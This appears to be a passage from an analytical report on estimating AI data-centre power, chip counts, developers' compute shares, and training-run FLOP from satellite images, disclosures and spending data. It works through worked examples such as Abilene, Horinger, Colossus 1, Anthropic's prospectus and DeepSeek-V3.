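Analysts sometimes know how many chips a site has and can calculate its power without looking at the cooling:

> IT power = number of chips × server power per chip × IT overhead

The IT overhead covers computing equipment outside the AI servers, and Epoch AI sets it at 1.14. It trusts this method more than the cooling model, but companies seldom disclose the number of chips. More often, the analysts have to run the calculation the other way:

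> number of chips = IT power ÷ (chip power × server overhead × IT overhead)

Server overhead is the power a complete AI server draws divided by the power its AI chips alone draw. For servers not built around Nvidia chips, Epoch AI multiplies the two overheads into a single factor of 1.74. With that factor, a site with 100 megawatts of IT power and 1,000-watt chips would have about 57,000 chips.

The analysts can't see the type of chip, so they usually infer it from what the owner had bought by the previous quarter, using the ownership data described earlier. For a Google site that opened in early 2026, they assume a mix of TPUv6e and TPUv7 chips. This method could easily become circular, because xAI's ownership figures and some of Amazon's are themselves based on the data centre estimates. Epoch AI says it infers chip types using only ownership data that doesn't come from those estimates.

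### Abilene, building by building

The Stargate site at Abilene is one of the best documented in the database. Epoch AI had six sources, including company statements, the cooling equipment and the chips, which put the total facility power of each building at between 139 and 190 megawatts. Its analysts chose 147 as the most trustworthy and consistent estimate. Choosing a figure well below the middle of the range seems sensible, since companies often build substations and cooling systems with spare capacity, but it still required judgement. Across the campus's eight buildings, the two ends of the range would give totals of about 1.1 and 1.5 gigawatts.

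Crusoe, which built the campus, reported 103 megawatts of IT power per building. Dividing each building's 147 megawatts of facility power by 103 gives a peak power usage effectiveness (PUE) of about 1.43, close to the default for companies other than hyperscalers. The eight buildings together have 824 megawatts of IT power and almost 1.2 gigawatts of facility power.

A rough calculation from the number of chips gives a similar answer. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* assumes that the first building has about 50,000 Nvidia processors, or 694 racks of 72. Lockwood's description of Fairwater rates this type of rack at 140 kilowatts. The racks would therefore need about 97 megawatts, or 111 megawatts after multiplying by the 1.14 overhead. That is 8% more than Crusoe's figure, which is reasonable for a calculation based on rated power.

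It is harder to tell when the chips start running. At Abilene, workers began clearing land in mid-2024, and by late September 2025 the first building looked finished, with cars parked neatly outside. Crusoe announced a few days later that the first phase was live. The third and fourth buildings also looked complete on 24 March 2026. But a month later Oracle, which owns the chips, wrote that 200 megawatts were operational at the site, only about the capacity of the first two buildings. Epoch AI therefore dated the start of operations in the third and fourth to late May, two months after they looked complete from above.

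In September Oracle told investors that it had delivered six buildings with 618 megawatts, exactly 103 megawatts per building. This is strong evidence that six buildings were ready, but weaker evidence of each building's power, because Oracle and Crusoe may have been using the same design figure. Oracle gave no date for the last two buildings. Epoch AI estimated early November, because Building 8 looked in March much as Building 3 had looked the previous September, and it allowed seven months from that stage to operation. This assumes that Building 3 opened in April. If Building 3 opened in late May, the date given in the same timeline, Building 8 would open in late November.

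An error of a few weeks matters little for most purposes, but forecasts made further ahead can be off by more. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) predicted that Abilene would pass one gigawatt of facility power in July 2026. That takes seven buildings at 147 megawatts each, so on the later timeline Abilene passed one gigawatt about four months late.

### Checking a company's schedule

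Images can be more reliable than a company's progress reports. The Federation of American Scientists compared the two for a 100-megawatt data centre in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates. Its builder, Khazna, announced in October 2024 that it had broken ground. A free Sentinel-2 image from the day before showed the outline of the site and disturbed soil, even at a resolution of ten metres per pixel.

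In April 2025 Khazna reported that the steel structures were complete. An image taken 18 days earlier showed that workers had not finished the foundations, and what appeared to be the steel frame was only nearing completion in August. The Federation of American Scientists acknowledges that Khazna may have meant something else by "steel structures". Khazna had originally promised operation by the third quarter of 2025, but in April it announced December 2026 for the first phase. The images fit the later date much better.

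The stages of construction are fairly easy to follow, from clearing, foundations, steel, roof and walls to power and cooling equipment. Images taken before the roof goes on may also show the floor layout for rows of racks, which gives a clue to capacity. The Federation of American Scientists notes that recent high-resolution images cost hundreds to several thousand dollars each and that clouds can block the view. Older images are cheaper and easier to get, so outsiders can often reconstruct a site's history more easily than they can check recent changes.

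### The other half of the world's computing power

Epoch AI estimated that its database of data centres covered 46% of the world's AI computing power on 3 December 2026, with a 90% interval of 30% to 79%. The world total comes from Epoch AI's chip sales data, so errors in that data also affect the percentage. When the database opened in November 2025, its 13 American sites accounted for about 15% of the chips delivered worldwide. By September 2026, it covered 44% with 86 sites, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. The next 13 sites added only about two percentage points, partly because the world's stock of chips was also growing.

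Some of the missing computing power is in older data centres, because the database mostly leaves out sites that opened before 2024. Much of it may be in sites of less than 100 megawatts, which attract less news coverage and are harder to recognise. The database generally includes an American site only if it will reach about 100 megawatts when complete. This is a serious limitation for a regulator, because 16 megawatts could take a developer past California's threshold in 90 days.

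Epoch AI's cooling model also does not cover Amazon's standard buildings, which can house tens of thousands of Trainium chips but have no obvious cooling fans outside. The analysts instead rely on other evidence, such as permits and company statements. They expect this design to become less practical as companies pack more power into each building.

Permits are not always available either, because some local governments don't put them online and rules vary widely between countries. Without permits, outsiders can say little about a site's eventual size until construction is under way. Even a published plan can change. Microsoft paused construction of Fairwater's second phase in January 2025. That November, Epoch AI forecast that the whole site would be running by September 2027, but by July 2026 it had moved the date to the second quarter of 2028. Politics can also limit a site's growth. Lordstown,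 Ohio, where OpenAI has a Stargate site, has banned future data centres, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate*.

The database therefore gives a lower bound on the world's AI computing power, while chip sales give an upper bound. The lower bound is approximate because the power estimates could be too high. About half of the total is unaccounted for, so having no known site is weak evidence that a developer lacks computing power.

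### Horinger

Huawei's campus at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, is harder to assess than Abilene. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* depends more on satellite images because, unlike the Abilene entry, it does not list regulatory filings or drone footage among its main evidence. The campus has three zones, and the analysts excluded the northern one because its buildings have too little cooling for AI chips.

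The analysts looked for moving fans to decide whether a building was running. Many satellites record different colours a fraction of a second apart, so a turning blade can leave coloured traces in the image. These traces appeared above the first building in June 2025. In March 2026 a second building had its cooling towers, but there was no water vapour above them and a crane still stood over the roof, so the analysts did not count it until they saw the fans turning in May. By August three buildings were running, with an estimated 170 megawatts of IT power. Turning fans are good evidence that a building is in use, but they don't show whether its racks are full.

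Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips*, an account of a report that Epoch AI published in November, gives a capacity of 286 megawatts for four buildings, one of them not yet running. The analysts compared this with a substation of 304 megawatts and backup generators of 230 megawatts, which are close enough to make the estimate plausible. But Epoch AI's entry for the site gives the same four buildings only 216 megawatts of IT power. The difference probably comes from a report that only about 76% of racks in the area are occupied, since 76% of 286 is about 217. If so, adjusting for occupancy changed the estimate by 70 megawatts, far more than the 18-megawatt gap between the original estimate and the substation's capacity.

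The chip count is even less certain. Xataka reports that the analysts estimated 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of the older 910B, based on Huawei's sales and an assumed delay before installation. Outsiders disagree widely about Huawei's sales, and the images don't show which chips are installed. The table shows how much the type of chip affects the result. The last column divides Epoch AI's estimates of computing power by its estimates of IT power.

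| Site | Chips | IT power | H100e | H100e per megawatt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abilene | Nvidia B200 and B300 | 824 MW | 1,019,000 | 1,240 |
| Fairwater, Wisconsin | Nvidia B200 | 369 MW | 446,000 | 1,210 |
| Omaha | Four kinds of Google TPU | 237 MW | 199,000 | 840 |
| New Carlisle | Amazon Trainium | 1,037 MW | 818,000 | 790 |
| Horinger | Huawei Ascend 910B and 910C | 170 MW | 81,000 | 480 |

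New Carlisle has more electrical power than Abilene but a fifth less computing capacity. A megawatt at Abilene provides about 2.6 times as much computing capacity as one at Horinger, a larger difference than the usual error in the power estimates. The H100e figures in the last column depend mostly on which chips the analysts think are there, so a wrong guess about the chips could easily cause a larger error than a miscounted fan. The usual error of a factor of 1.4 applies only to the power estimates, and the error in H100e must usually be larger.

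The broad comparison with the United States is more reliable. In early November, Epoch AI estimated that Horinger had 7% of Colossus 2's computing power. Even if the true figure were twice as high, Horinger would still be far behind.

### Chips, users and workloads

Late in 2024, Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz argued that satellite images were of limited use for tracking computing power, because the number of chips, their type and their power consumption were hard to determine from them. The Federation of American Scientists replies that images can still verify visible infrastructure and give a broad estimate of capacity. The database supports the Federation's view on power, at least for large sites with recognisable cooling. Heim and Pilz still seem largely right about chips, since the best counts come from companies and the others from sales data.

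Images can show that a large site exists, when its buildings went up and roughly how much power it can use. They show much less about the tenant, so an analyst can measure a building quite well and still not know which company's total to add it to. The database lists OpenAI and Microsoft as the "likely" users of Fairwater and marks Google DeepMind's use of Omaha as speculative. For a site in Ulanqab, also in Inner Mongolia, Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* says only that ByteDance "possibly" owns and uses the chips.

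Even at Abilene, where the user is known to be OpenAI, a photograph can't show whether the chips are training a model or answering customers' questions, because both produce heat and need the same fans. Thermal images may eventually help outsiders judge how heavily a site is used. The Federation of American Scientists points to HotSat-2, a commercial satellite launched in March 2026 that can measure heat with a resolution of up to 3.5 metres. Its images might reveal that half of a campus was idle, which would be better than assuming that installed equipment is in use. But they would look much the same whether the chips were training one large model, running thousands of small experiments or serving a chatbot.

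## Who uses the capacity and how much of it goes to training

To estimate how much of a data center's measured computing power goes to a training run, an outsider has to account for two splits. Several companies may share the site, and each divides its share among final training runs, experiments and inference. Deal announcements rarely disclose either split. The best public evidence comes from developers' statements about their total power capacity, reports of what they spend on cloud computing and, since October 2026, Anthropic's prospectus.

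### Capacity by developer

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* (2026) is a dataset of the computing power that five American developers have available for research, training and inference. It covers OpenAI, Anthropic, SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) and two divisions of larger companies, Google DeepMind and Meta Superintelligence Labs. The dataset counts a developer as using every chip it has access to. Some of these chips may be idle at times, and Epoch AI does not model how busy they are.

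The latest estimates are for the end of 2025. The table gives medians in H100e, with 90% ranges in brackets.

| Developer | End of 2024 | End of 2025 | Main evidence for 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 384,000 (276,000–485,000) | 1.74 million (1.25–2.19 million) | Its own statement of power capacity |
| Google DeepMind | 420,000 (214,000–775,000) | 1.58 million (1.01–2.55 million) | Google's chips and a guess at DeepMind's share |
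| Anthropic | 209,000 (145,000–298,000) | 1.19 million (0.84–1.72 million) | OpenAI's estimate of Anthropic's power capacity |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 248,000 (124,000–480,000) | 1.00 million (0.61–1.64 million) | Meta's chips and a guess at the lab's share |
| SpaceXAI | 203,000 (171,000–237,000) | 635,000 (587,000–787,000) | Chip counts at the two Colossus sites |

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gave a slightly lower figure for SpaceXAI (615,000) than the table does. The table's figure reflects a one-in-three chance that some of a second block of chips at Colossus 2 was already running.

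The estimate for OpenAI is one of the firmer ones because the company disclosed its power capacity. Epoch AI mainly had to work out which Nvidia chips were using that power. It assumed that the chips OpenAI added each year matched the mix Nvidia had sold half a quarter to two quarters earlier.

The figure for Anthropic's power capacity comes from a competitor, OpenAI, which told investors in a memo that Anthropic had 1.4 gigawatts at the end of 2025. OpenAI may have been biased, so Epoch AI allowed for anything from 1.0 to 1.9 gigawatts. Epoch AI also had to guess how much of the power went to Amazon's Trainium2 chips, which do less computation per watt than Anthropic's other chips, but raising Trainium2's share from 20% to 80% lowers the compute estimate by only 15%.

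Reported spending fits the memo less well. Anthropic reportedly spent $6.8 billion on cloud computing in 2025, about 42% as much as OpenAI, yet by the memo's figures it had roughly three-quarters of OpenAI's power. Anthropic may have added most of its capacity late in the year or paid less for each chip. Epoch AI had no power figure for Anthropic for 2024, so it relied on spending alone. When it applied the same method to OpenAI, its 2024 result was about a third higher than the one based on power. Anthropic's apparent growth of almost sixfold in 2025 comes from comparing results from two methods, so it could easily be off by a similar amount.

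DeepMind and Meta's lab are the most uncertain, because their parent companies have many other uses for AI chips. Epoch AI estimates that about 3.4 million of the 5 million H100e that Google owned were running at the end of 2025. Google's chief financial officer has said that around half of its machine-learning compute went to Google Cloud, which rents chips to other companies but also runs DeepMind's Gemini models for business customers. DeepMind's share of the whole is therefore:

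> (Cloud's share × DeepMind's part of Cloud) + (the remaining share × DeepMind's part of the remainder)

With Epoch AI's middle values, this is (50% × 35%) + (50% × 57%), or 46%. The 35% and 57% are largely guesses. SemiAnalysis has estimated that DeepMind's training alone takes about 40% of Google's computing power. If that were right, and half went to Cloud, only 10% would be left for the consumer versions of Gemini, advertising, search and everything else. One of the two figures is probably wrong, or they measure different things. Google didn't say whether "half" referred to power, money or operations.

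Meta has a similar problem, because it needs AI chips to choose the posts and advertisements people see on its social networks. Early in 2025 it said that most of that year's capital spending would support this core business. Later that year it hired AI researchers aggressively and promised its new lab "industry-leading levels of compute". Epoch AI assumes that the lab gets between 33% and 80% of Meta's running chips, but calls this assumption "pretty rough and 'vibe-sy'".

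These ranges are too wide to show whether OpenAI or DeepMind had more computing power. But they support Epoch AI's broader conclusion from May that the five developers together probably used less than half of the world's AI computing power. The medians add up to about 6.1 million H100e, or 38% of the 16 million that Epoch AI thinks were running.

The figures are also almost a year old. Anthropic spent more on compute in the third quarter of 2026 than in all of 2025. At $2 to $3 per H100e-hour, the $9.86 billion it spent that quarter would have paid for roughly 1.5 to 2.25 million H100e running throughout the quarter. This estimate is rough because the prices Anthropic pays are secret and the total includes some infrastructure other than chips.

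### Models that run on a partner's cloud

Businesses can buy access to OpenAI's and Anthropic's models from cloud providers instead of from the developers. Microsoft runs OpenAI's models on its Azure cloud service, and Amazon, Google and Microsoft all offer Anthropic's Claude. The developer can earn money from this use but may be unable to move the chips involved to research.

Epoch AI follows each company's own accounting. Anthropic pays for the compute behind these sales and records all of the revenue, so Epoch AI counts the chips as Anthropic's. OpenAI didn't pay for the chips that Microsoft used, and before 2026 it recorded only its 20% share of the revenue. Epoch AI therefore doesn't add those chips to OpenAI's total, and thinks OpenAI's power figures probably leave them out too.

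The chips Microsoft used for OpenAI's models may have equaled as much as 25% of OpenAI's own fleet. Anthropic reportedly paid its cloud partners $360 million as their share of revenue in 2025. Epoch AI inferred from this that sales through partners totaled roughly $1 billion, and from that total it concluded that these sales used about 10% of Anthropic's computing power. Four months earlier, Epoch AI had put the share at roughly 25%.

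The table counts partners' chips for Anthropic but not for OpenAI, which makes OpenAI's lead look smaller than it was, at 46%. The lead was as much as 83% if both totals include partners' chips (up to 2.2 million H100e to 1.19 million), and 63% if neither does (1.74 million to about 1.07 million).

### Colossus 1 changes hands

xAI built Colossus 1 in Memphis in 2024 to train Grok, its family of models. The data centre now belongs to SpaceX, and since May 2026 Anthropic has rented all of it. According to Tom's Hardware's *Musk's Colossus 1 AI supercomputer's inefficient mixed-architecture design*, Anthropic planned to use it mainly to raise the usage limits for Claude's paying customers. So a rocket company owns a site that an AI developer built for training, and a competing developer rents it for inference.

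Epoch AI estimates Colossus 1's capacity at about 276,000 H100 equivalents and assumes that xAI used all of it until the deal. That capacity was 43% of SpaceXAI's estimated total at the end of 2025 and would have added 23% to Anthropic's. An outsider who missed the deal would have kept attributing all of it to SpaceXAI instead of Anthropic.

Colossus 2's capacity is harder to assign because more than one company uses it. In the prospectus passage that Willison quoted, SpaceX wrote that it was training Grok 5 there but did not say how much of the site Anthropic had. Epoch AI estimated that Colossus 1 and 2 together had about 1.4 million H100e in mid-2026. Subtracting Colossus 1 leaves 1.1 million for SpaceXAI, or less if Anthropic was using much of Colossus 2. SpaceX also agreed to rent Google 110,000 chips from October, probably equal to another 280,000 H100e, and made a smaller deal with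 the start-up Reflection AI.

SpaceX's reasons for giving up Colossus 1 are not entirely clear. Tom's Hardware relays an explanation from Mirae Asset Securities, a South Korean investment bank, that the site's mix of chips makes it inefficient for training. The site has about 150,000 H100s, 50,000 H200s and 20,000 newer GB200s. In a large training run the chips advance in step, so the fast ones have to wait for the slow ones. xAI's utilisation was reportedly 11%, compared with 40% or more at Meta and Google. A mixed site suits inference better, because separate groups of chips can answer separate requests.

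The mixture of chips can't explain most of that shortfall. An H200 has the same peak speed as an H100, and a GB200 is about 2.5 times as fast. If every chip had to work at the pace of an H100, the site would still have 88% of its combined peak speed. xAI could also have trained on the 150,000 H100s alone. Either xAI had other problems with the site or the 11% figure is wrong.

Colossus 1 may also let Anthropic do more training, even if Anthropic never trains a model there, because every customer request it sends to the Memphis site frees some capacity elsewhere.

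Even a site with one user can switch between training and inference during the day. Albergotti (2025), in *AWS' mega multistate AI data center is powering Anthropic's Claude*, described how Anthropic used Project Rainier, a group of Amazon data centres in Indiana, Mississippi and Pennsylvania. Most of the chips handled inference. In the evening, Anthropic used some of them for training runs, which it paused during the day when customer demand rose. Neither "training site" nor "inference site" would therefore have described Rainier accurately throughout the day.

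### What developers spend on research and inference

Spending is better evidence than buildings of how a company divides its own capacity. The earliest useful breakdown is for OpenAI in 2024. Press reports gave its costs as $3 billion for training compute, $1.8 billion for inference and $1 billion for research compute. The research figure was one year's portion of a cost that OpenAI was spreading over "multiple years". Epoch AI guessed that this meant two years, so it doubled the figure to $2 billion and added the $3 billion for training to get $5 billion for R&D compute.

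These numbers came from documents that OpenAI showed investors in September 2024, so the last quarter was a projection. They also presumably leave out what Microsoft spent on running OpenAI's models for its own customers.

Epoch AI later made a similar comparison for Anthropic, MiniMax and Z.ai. The last column of the table shows R&D compute as a share of R&D and inference compute combined.

| Company and period | R&D compute | Inference compute | R&D share |
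|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | $1.8 billion | 74% |
| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.1 billion | $2.7 billion | 60% |
| MiniMax, January to September 2025 | $142 million | $38 million | 79% |
| Z.ai, January to June 2025 | $183 million | $9 million | 95% |

The figures for the two Chinese companies come from their share-listing documents, and Anthropic's come from press reports. Epoch AI estimated Anthropic's inference cost indirectly, from The Information's report of $4.5 billion in revenue and a 40% gross margin, by treating the other 60% of revenue as the cost of inference. Zvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, quotes a Wall Street Journal report that Anthropic's draft prospectus put its 2025 compute spending at $7.3 billion. Epoch AI's total of $6.8 billion was about 7% too low, which is quite good for an estimate based on leaks, but this comparison checks only the total, not the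 split.

R&D compute still covers much more than final training runs. To estimate the cost of OpenAI's final runs, Epoch AI looked at models released or announced from about the second quarter of 2024 to the first quarter of 2025. For GPT-4.5, one of the largest, it assumed 40,000 to 100,000 H100s running for 90 to 165 days, at $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. The cost is $130 million with all the low values and $1.2 billion with all the high ones. Even the higher figure is less than a quarter of the $5 billion.

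Denain and Wu estimate that final training runs made up 9.6% of R&D compute spending at OpenAI, 12.3% at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax. MiniMax's share depends heavily on one video model, Hailuo 02, which could have cost from $5 million to $51 million to train. Without the Hailuo models the share falls to 12.2%, but this is too low because the R&D total still includes spending on them.

A company that is catching up can learn from the leaders what works, so it should need fewer experiments and spend a larger share on final runs. MiniMax fits this idea, but Z.ai does not. Denain and Wu don't draw a conclusion either way, because there are only three companies and the ranges are so wide.

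They also note that these are shares of spending. Experiments tend to have lower utilisation than final runs, because chips sit idle between jobs and some jobs fail. A final run that takes 10% of the budget therefore probably performs more than 10% of the operations.

Growth in a company's R&D spending doesn't reliably show whether its final training runs are getting larger. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI used less compute for GPT-5's final run than for GPT-4.5's, even though OpenAI's spending on R&D compute was on course to rise from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025. An outsider who scaled up the 2024 run in line with the budget would have wrongly expected an increase.

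### The split in Anthropic's prospectus

Anthropic's prospectus gives the best current figures for one company. The company's compute and infrastructure costs were $8.95 billion in the first half of 2026, of which $2.38 billion went to serving paying customers. The other $6.57 billion includes free use of Claude, which Tom's Hardware estimates cost at most $640 million. That leaves at least $5.93 billion for training, research and Anthropic's internal use of its own models.

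| | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| All compute and infrastructure | $2.33 billion | $8.95 billion |
| Serving customers | $1.02 billion | $2.38 billion |
| Free use of Claude, at most | $119 million | $640 million |
| Training, research and internal use, at least | $1.20 billion | $5.93 billion |

The share of Anthropic's compute that went to serving customers fell from 44% to 27%, although revenue grew fourteenfold. A growing business therefore doesn't necessarily use a larger share of its compute for inference. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI moved the other way, from using a clear majority of its compute for R&D in 2024 to dividing it roughly evenly between R&D and inference in 2025. According to Tom's Hardware, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has estimated that about half of the AI industry's compute spending goes to inference. Applying that figure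 to Anthropic in early 2026 would have overstated the cost of serving paying customers by almost a factor of two.

None of this shows how much Anthropic spent on a final training run. The company describes its compute as "a single, shared resource across all workloads" and doesn't disclose how it divides it among training, research and serving. CNN Chile reports that Anthropic manages its Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD chips as one pool and assigns capacity wherever it is most productive. An outsider therefore can't identify a group of chips or a contract used only for training.

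Besides experiments, the $5.93 billion includes the cost of Anthropic's own staff using Claude, which is inference even though no customer pays for it. If final runs took the same share as at the companies that Denain and Wu studied, they would have cost Anthropic between $570 million and $1.3 billion in those six months, across all the models it was training. But those shares come from other companies in 2024 and 2025, and Anthropic's could be quite different. The prospectus supports only an upper limit of several billion dollars on that cost.

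Spending may also be a poor measure of how many chips each activity gets, because Anthropic pays more for short-term capacity. If it counted that capacity as a cost of serving customers, inference would take a larger share of the money than of the chips. The split may also have changed since June. Anthropic spent more on compute in the third quarter than in the first half of the year. According to The Tribune's *Anthropic revenue surges 1,127% to USD 17 billion in Q3* (2026), it told investors that customers wanted more computing power than it had, so it has to choose between customers and its own researchers when it assigns chips.

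### Why reinforcement learning blurs the line

Reinforcement learning makes training harder to separate from inference, even for someone with full access to a company's records. The model makes many attempts at a task, such as repairing a piece of code. Generating these attempts is technically inference, since the model is producing outputs just as it does for customers, but the purpose is to train the model.

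The earlier rule of thumb for counting operations shows how large the inference part can be. Generating a token takes about two operations per parameter, and training on one takes about six. Suppose a model generates 16 attempts of equal length and the developer trains it on the best four. Generating all 16 takes 16 × 2 = 32 units of computation and training on four of them takes 4 × 6 = 24, so inference accounts for about 57% of the operations.

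Writing takes an even larger share of chip time. A model writes one token at a time, and the chip spends much of each step fetching parameters from memory rather than calculating. Denain and Wu therefore assume much lower utilisation for reinforcement learning than for pre-training. If the chips in the example reached 10% utilisation while writing and 30% while training, writing would take 80% of the time.

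A company's accounts normally classify costs by purpose, so the attempts should fall under R&D along with the rest of the training. Anthropic's 27% is therefore the share for serving paying customers. The share for inference in the technical sense, which also includes the attempts, must be higher. Someone who measured what the chips were doing might see mostly inference and conclude that the company was mainly serving customers, when it was training its next model.

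Writing attempts and updating the model don't have to happen in the same place. Writing attempts needs much less coordination between chips, so a developer could do it at a site with mixed hardware, like Colossus 1, and update the model elsewhere. A data centre that only performs inference might therefore still be contributing to a training run.

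## Estimating the compute of a single training run

An outsider who knew how many chips a developer uses for research would still have to estimate the computation used to train any one model. Developers of open models, which anyone can download, often publish enough for a decent estimate. Developers of closed models, which customers can use only through an online service, usually don't disclose the model's size, its training data or the length of the run. Analysts have two standard formulas, one that uses facts about the model and one that uses facts about the machines. When they have neither set of facts, they use test scores.

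### Parameters and tokens

When Epoch AI knows enough about a model, it prefers to count the operations:

> FLOP ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

To produce the output, a chip uses two of the six operations: it multiplies an incoming number by the parameter and adds the product to a running total. It uses the other four to work backwards from the error, with one multiplication and addition to pass the error back to the previous layer and another to find how changing the parameter would reduce the error. If the developer trains on the same text twice, its tokens count twice.

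The word "active" matters for mixture-of-experts models, which contain many sub-networks and send each token through only a few of them. LongCat 2.0, from the Chinese company Meituan, has 1.6 trillion parameters but uses an average of about 48 billion for each token. Meituan trained it on more than 35 trillion tokens. *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* (Tech Buzz China and Cunningham, 2026) estimates from these figures that the training run used 1.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP, right at the EU's threshold. Counting all 1.6 trillion parameters would have given 3.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, well above California's threshold.

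The formula leaves out some computation, including attention, in which a model compares each token with others in the text. It also counts only the tokens entered, so an estimate based on pre-training tokens misses reinforcement learning. Tech Buzz China and Cunningham therefore treat their result as an order-of-magnitude estimate. That seems a little too cautious when the developer has disclosed both inputs. Epoch AI would normally expect such an estimate to be within a factor of three of the actual figure.

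### Chips and time

The other formula starts with the most a group of chips could do and reduces it to what they actually did:

> FLOP = chips × peak FLOP/s × utilisation × seconds

Chips fall short of their peak because they spend time waiting for numbers to arrive from memory or from other chips. Developers rarely publish utilisation, which is why Epoch AI trusts this method less. For ImageGPT, for example, OpenAI reported roughly 2,500 days of work on Nvidia's V100 chip. Epoch AI assumed 16-bit arithmetic and 30% utilisation:

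> 2,500 days × 86,400 seconds × 1.25 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s × 0.3 ≈ 8.1 × 10²¹ FLOP

At 50% utilisation the answer would have been 1.35 × 10²² FLOP.

Calendar time also overstates the time spent on productive training, because a large run stops and restarts when machines fail. When Tech Buzz China and Cunningham estimated how long LongCat took to train, they assumed that the run made progress only 40 to 75% of the time, with 30% utilisation during those periods. Their base case was about 33 days on 50,000 chips. An outsider needs both corrections to estimate compute from a run's start and end dates, but only the utilisation figure if the productive chip-hours are known.

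### Working backwards from test scores

If a developer discloses nothing about a model or the machines used to train it, analysts can still estimate its training compute from its scores on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions. Epoch AI collects the scores of many models with known training compute on many benchmarks, and for each benchmark it fits an S-shaped curve that relates score to compute. It then uses the curve to estimate, from the score of a model with unknown compute, how many FLOP its training took. Epoch AI checks the result by repeating the estimate with some of the scores left out, and combines it with what it knows about the developer's chips.

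The method assumes that the unknown model uses compute about as efficiently as the models used to fit the curve. When Epoch AI estimated the compute of leading 2024 language models, it compared them only with models at least roughly as efficient as Meta's Llama 3 family. The estimate can still be too high if a developer has more efficient methods. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes a model that uses far fewer active parameters than DeepSeek's earlier V4-Pro but performs about as well before post-training, partly because of better data. The two models' scores would give similar compute estimates even if the actual amounts differed.

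Compute estimates based on benchmark scores become circular when someone uses them to study how compute affects capability. If a model took 10²⁵ FLOP to train but scores as well as a typical model trained with 5 × 10²⁵, its estimate will be the larger figure. On a chart of scores against estimated compute, the model falls exactly on the curve and seems to confirm it, even though it is an exception. Epoch AI labels these estimates so that researchers can exclude them from such studies.

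### What a one-gigawatt site could train

For a closed model, an outsider may know little more than the size of a data centre its developer uses. A site with one gigawatt of IT power can run about 480,000 Nvidia GB200-generation chips. Each has a peak 8-bit speed of about 5 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, so their combined peak is about 2.4 × 10²¹ FLOP/s. At 35% utilisation, a training run using the whole site would pass California's threshold in about 33 hours and reach about 6.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP in 90 days.

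The number of chips fits what is known about Abilene. A gigawatt of IT power would support 485,000 chips at the ratio in Abilene's first building, or about 450,000 based on the rated power of Nvidia's racks. If the gigawatt is facility power instead, Abilene's ratio gives only about 340,000. Epoch AI believes most frontier training runs use 8-bit arithmetic, but if this one used 16-bit arithmetic, the peak speed would be half as high.

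The other inputs are mostly guesses. Each of the first four rows in the table changes one of them and keeps the rest at the values above. The range for power matches the usual error in estimates from satellite images and permits.

| Input | Range | Resulting FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Utilisation | 20% to 40% | 3.7 × 10²⁷ to 7.5 × 10²⁷ |
| Length of run | 30 to 180 days | 2.2 × 10²⁷ to 1.3 × 10²⁸ |
| Share of site | 10% to 100% | 6.5 × 10²⁶ to 6.5 × 10²⁷ |
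| Power | 1.4 times too high or too low | 4.7 × 10²⁷ to 9.1 × 10²⁷ |
| **All four together** | | **8.9 × 10²⁵ to 2.1 × 10²⁸** |

The highest total is about 235 times the lowest. All four inputs are unlikely to be at the same extreme, so the realistic spread is narrower. If the inputs vary independently across these ranges, nine out of ten results fall within a roughly 20-fold range. Better satellite images would hardly reduce the uncertainty, because most of it comes from the length of the run and the share of the site it uses.

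The site's capacity therefore limits how much compute a developer could have used for training there, but the actual amount may be lower. It would be zero if the site spent all 90 days running inference for customers.

### DeepSeek-V3, a claim outsiders can test

DeepSeek disclosed much more about V3 than a closed developer normally would. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), the model has 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active for each token, and was pre-trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. The whole run took 2.788 million chip-hours on Nvidia's H800. Pre-training took 2.664 million, training it to handle longer texts took another 119,000, and post-training took 5,000.

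An outsider can use these figures in both formulas. The one for parameters and tokens gives:

> 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

Running at their 16-bit peak of 989 teraFLOPS, the H800s would have performed 9.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP in 2.788 million GPU-hours. The two results agree if the chips achieved 33% of their peak, or 35% counting only the pre-training hours. Both figures are within the normal range of 30 to 50%.

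The 16-bit peak may not be the right one to use, because DeepSeek did much of the arithmetic in 8-bit. Its cluster reached only about 17% of the chips' 8-bit peak. An outsider who knew only the chip-hours and assumed 35% of that peak would have estimated 7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about twice the figure from parameters and tokens. If a gigawatt site also reached only 17%, its 90-day total would halve to about 3.2 × 10²⁷ FLOP.

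The two formulas agree, so DeepSeek's figures are consistent, but they could still be false because all of them come from DeepSeek and nobody outside the company measured utilisation. Any total between about 1.8 and 3.1 million chip-hours would have implied a utilisation between 30% and 50% and looked just as reasonable. A company that wanted to understate its chip-hours could easily report a total from the low end of that range.

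Outsiders can check some of the inputs in other ways. DeepSeek released the model, so its size is hard to misstate, and *Memory Analysis on the Training Course of DeepSeek Models* (2025) added up the parameters layer by layer and also got 671 billion. Bloomberg's *Nvidia Worked to ‘Co-Design’ DeepSeek Model, US Lawmaker Says* (2026) describes a letter from John Moolenaar, the Republican chair of the House China committee. Citing records he had obtained, he wrote that Nvidia had helped DeepSeek get more out of its H800 chips for R1, DeepSeek's reasoning model. The letter supports DeepSeek's account of which chips it used, but not how many hours they ran. We also have only DeepSeek's word for the number of training tokens, because nobody can count them by inspecting the finished model.

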